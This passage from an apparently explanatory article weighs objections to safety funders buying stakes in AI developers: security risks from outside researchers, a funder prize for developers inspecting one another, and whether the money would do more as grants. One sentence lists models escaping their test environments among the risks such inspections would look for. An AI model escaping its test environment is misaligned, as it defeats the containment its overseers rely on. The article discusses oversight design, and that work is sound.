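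Developers' own objection is security. Each person with access to a model's internals gives attackers another way to reach them, and METR's two security incidents in 2026 show that attackers target evaluators. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers and having researchers use its equipment would address much of this risk. Researchers could still learn commercial secrets and take them to another employer. The developer could ask them to accept limits on where they work next, though good researchers might then turn the job down.

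Some funders are trying to improve security and outside scrutiny together. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances with Moskovitz, has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting a system in which frontier developers inspect one another under independent supervision. The inspections would look for security risks before release, such as leaks from a laboratory or models escaping their test environments. A developer that admits its rivals' staff would find it harder to argue that admitting a few safety researchers is too risky. Manifund has not reported a winner, and the prize is small compared with what a leak could cost.

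The last objection is that the money could do more elsewhere. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. A billion dollars would pay for six grants of that size. Coefficient argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money in two years. If a funder held $1 billion in shares until 2029, those organisations would lose that time even if the funder made a profit.

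However, safety funders may soon have more money than they can spend well. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that share offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, according to Semafor. If even 1 percent of that went to AI safety, it would be twice what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give this year. Buying a stake would then displace fewer good grants. But Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time, and an unusual investment with a research contract attached would take a lot of it. A funder short of staff could instead give the money to an evaluator that a developer already trusts, and let the evaluator negotiate.
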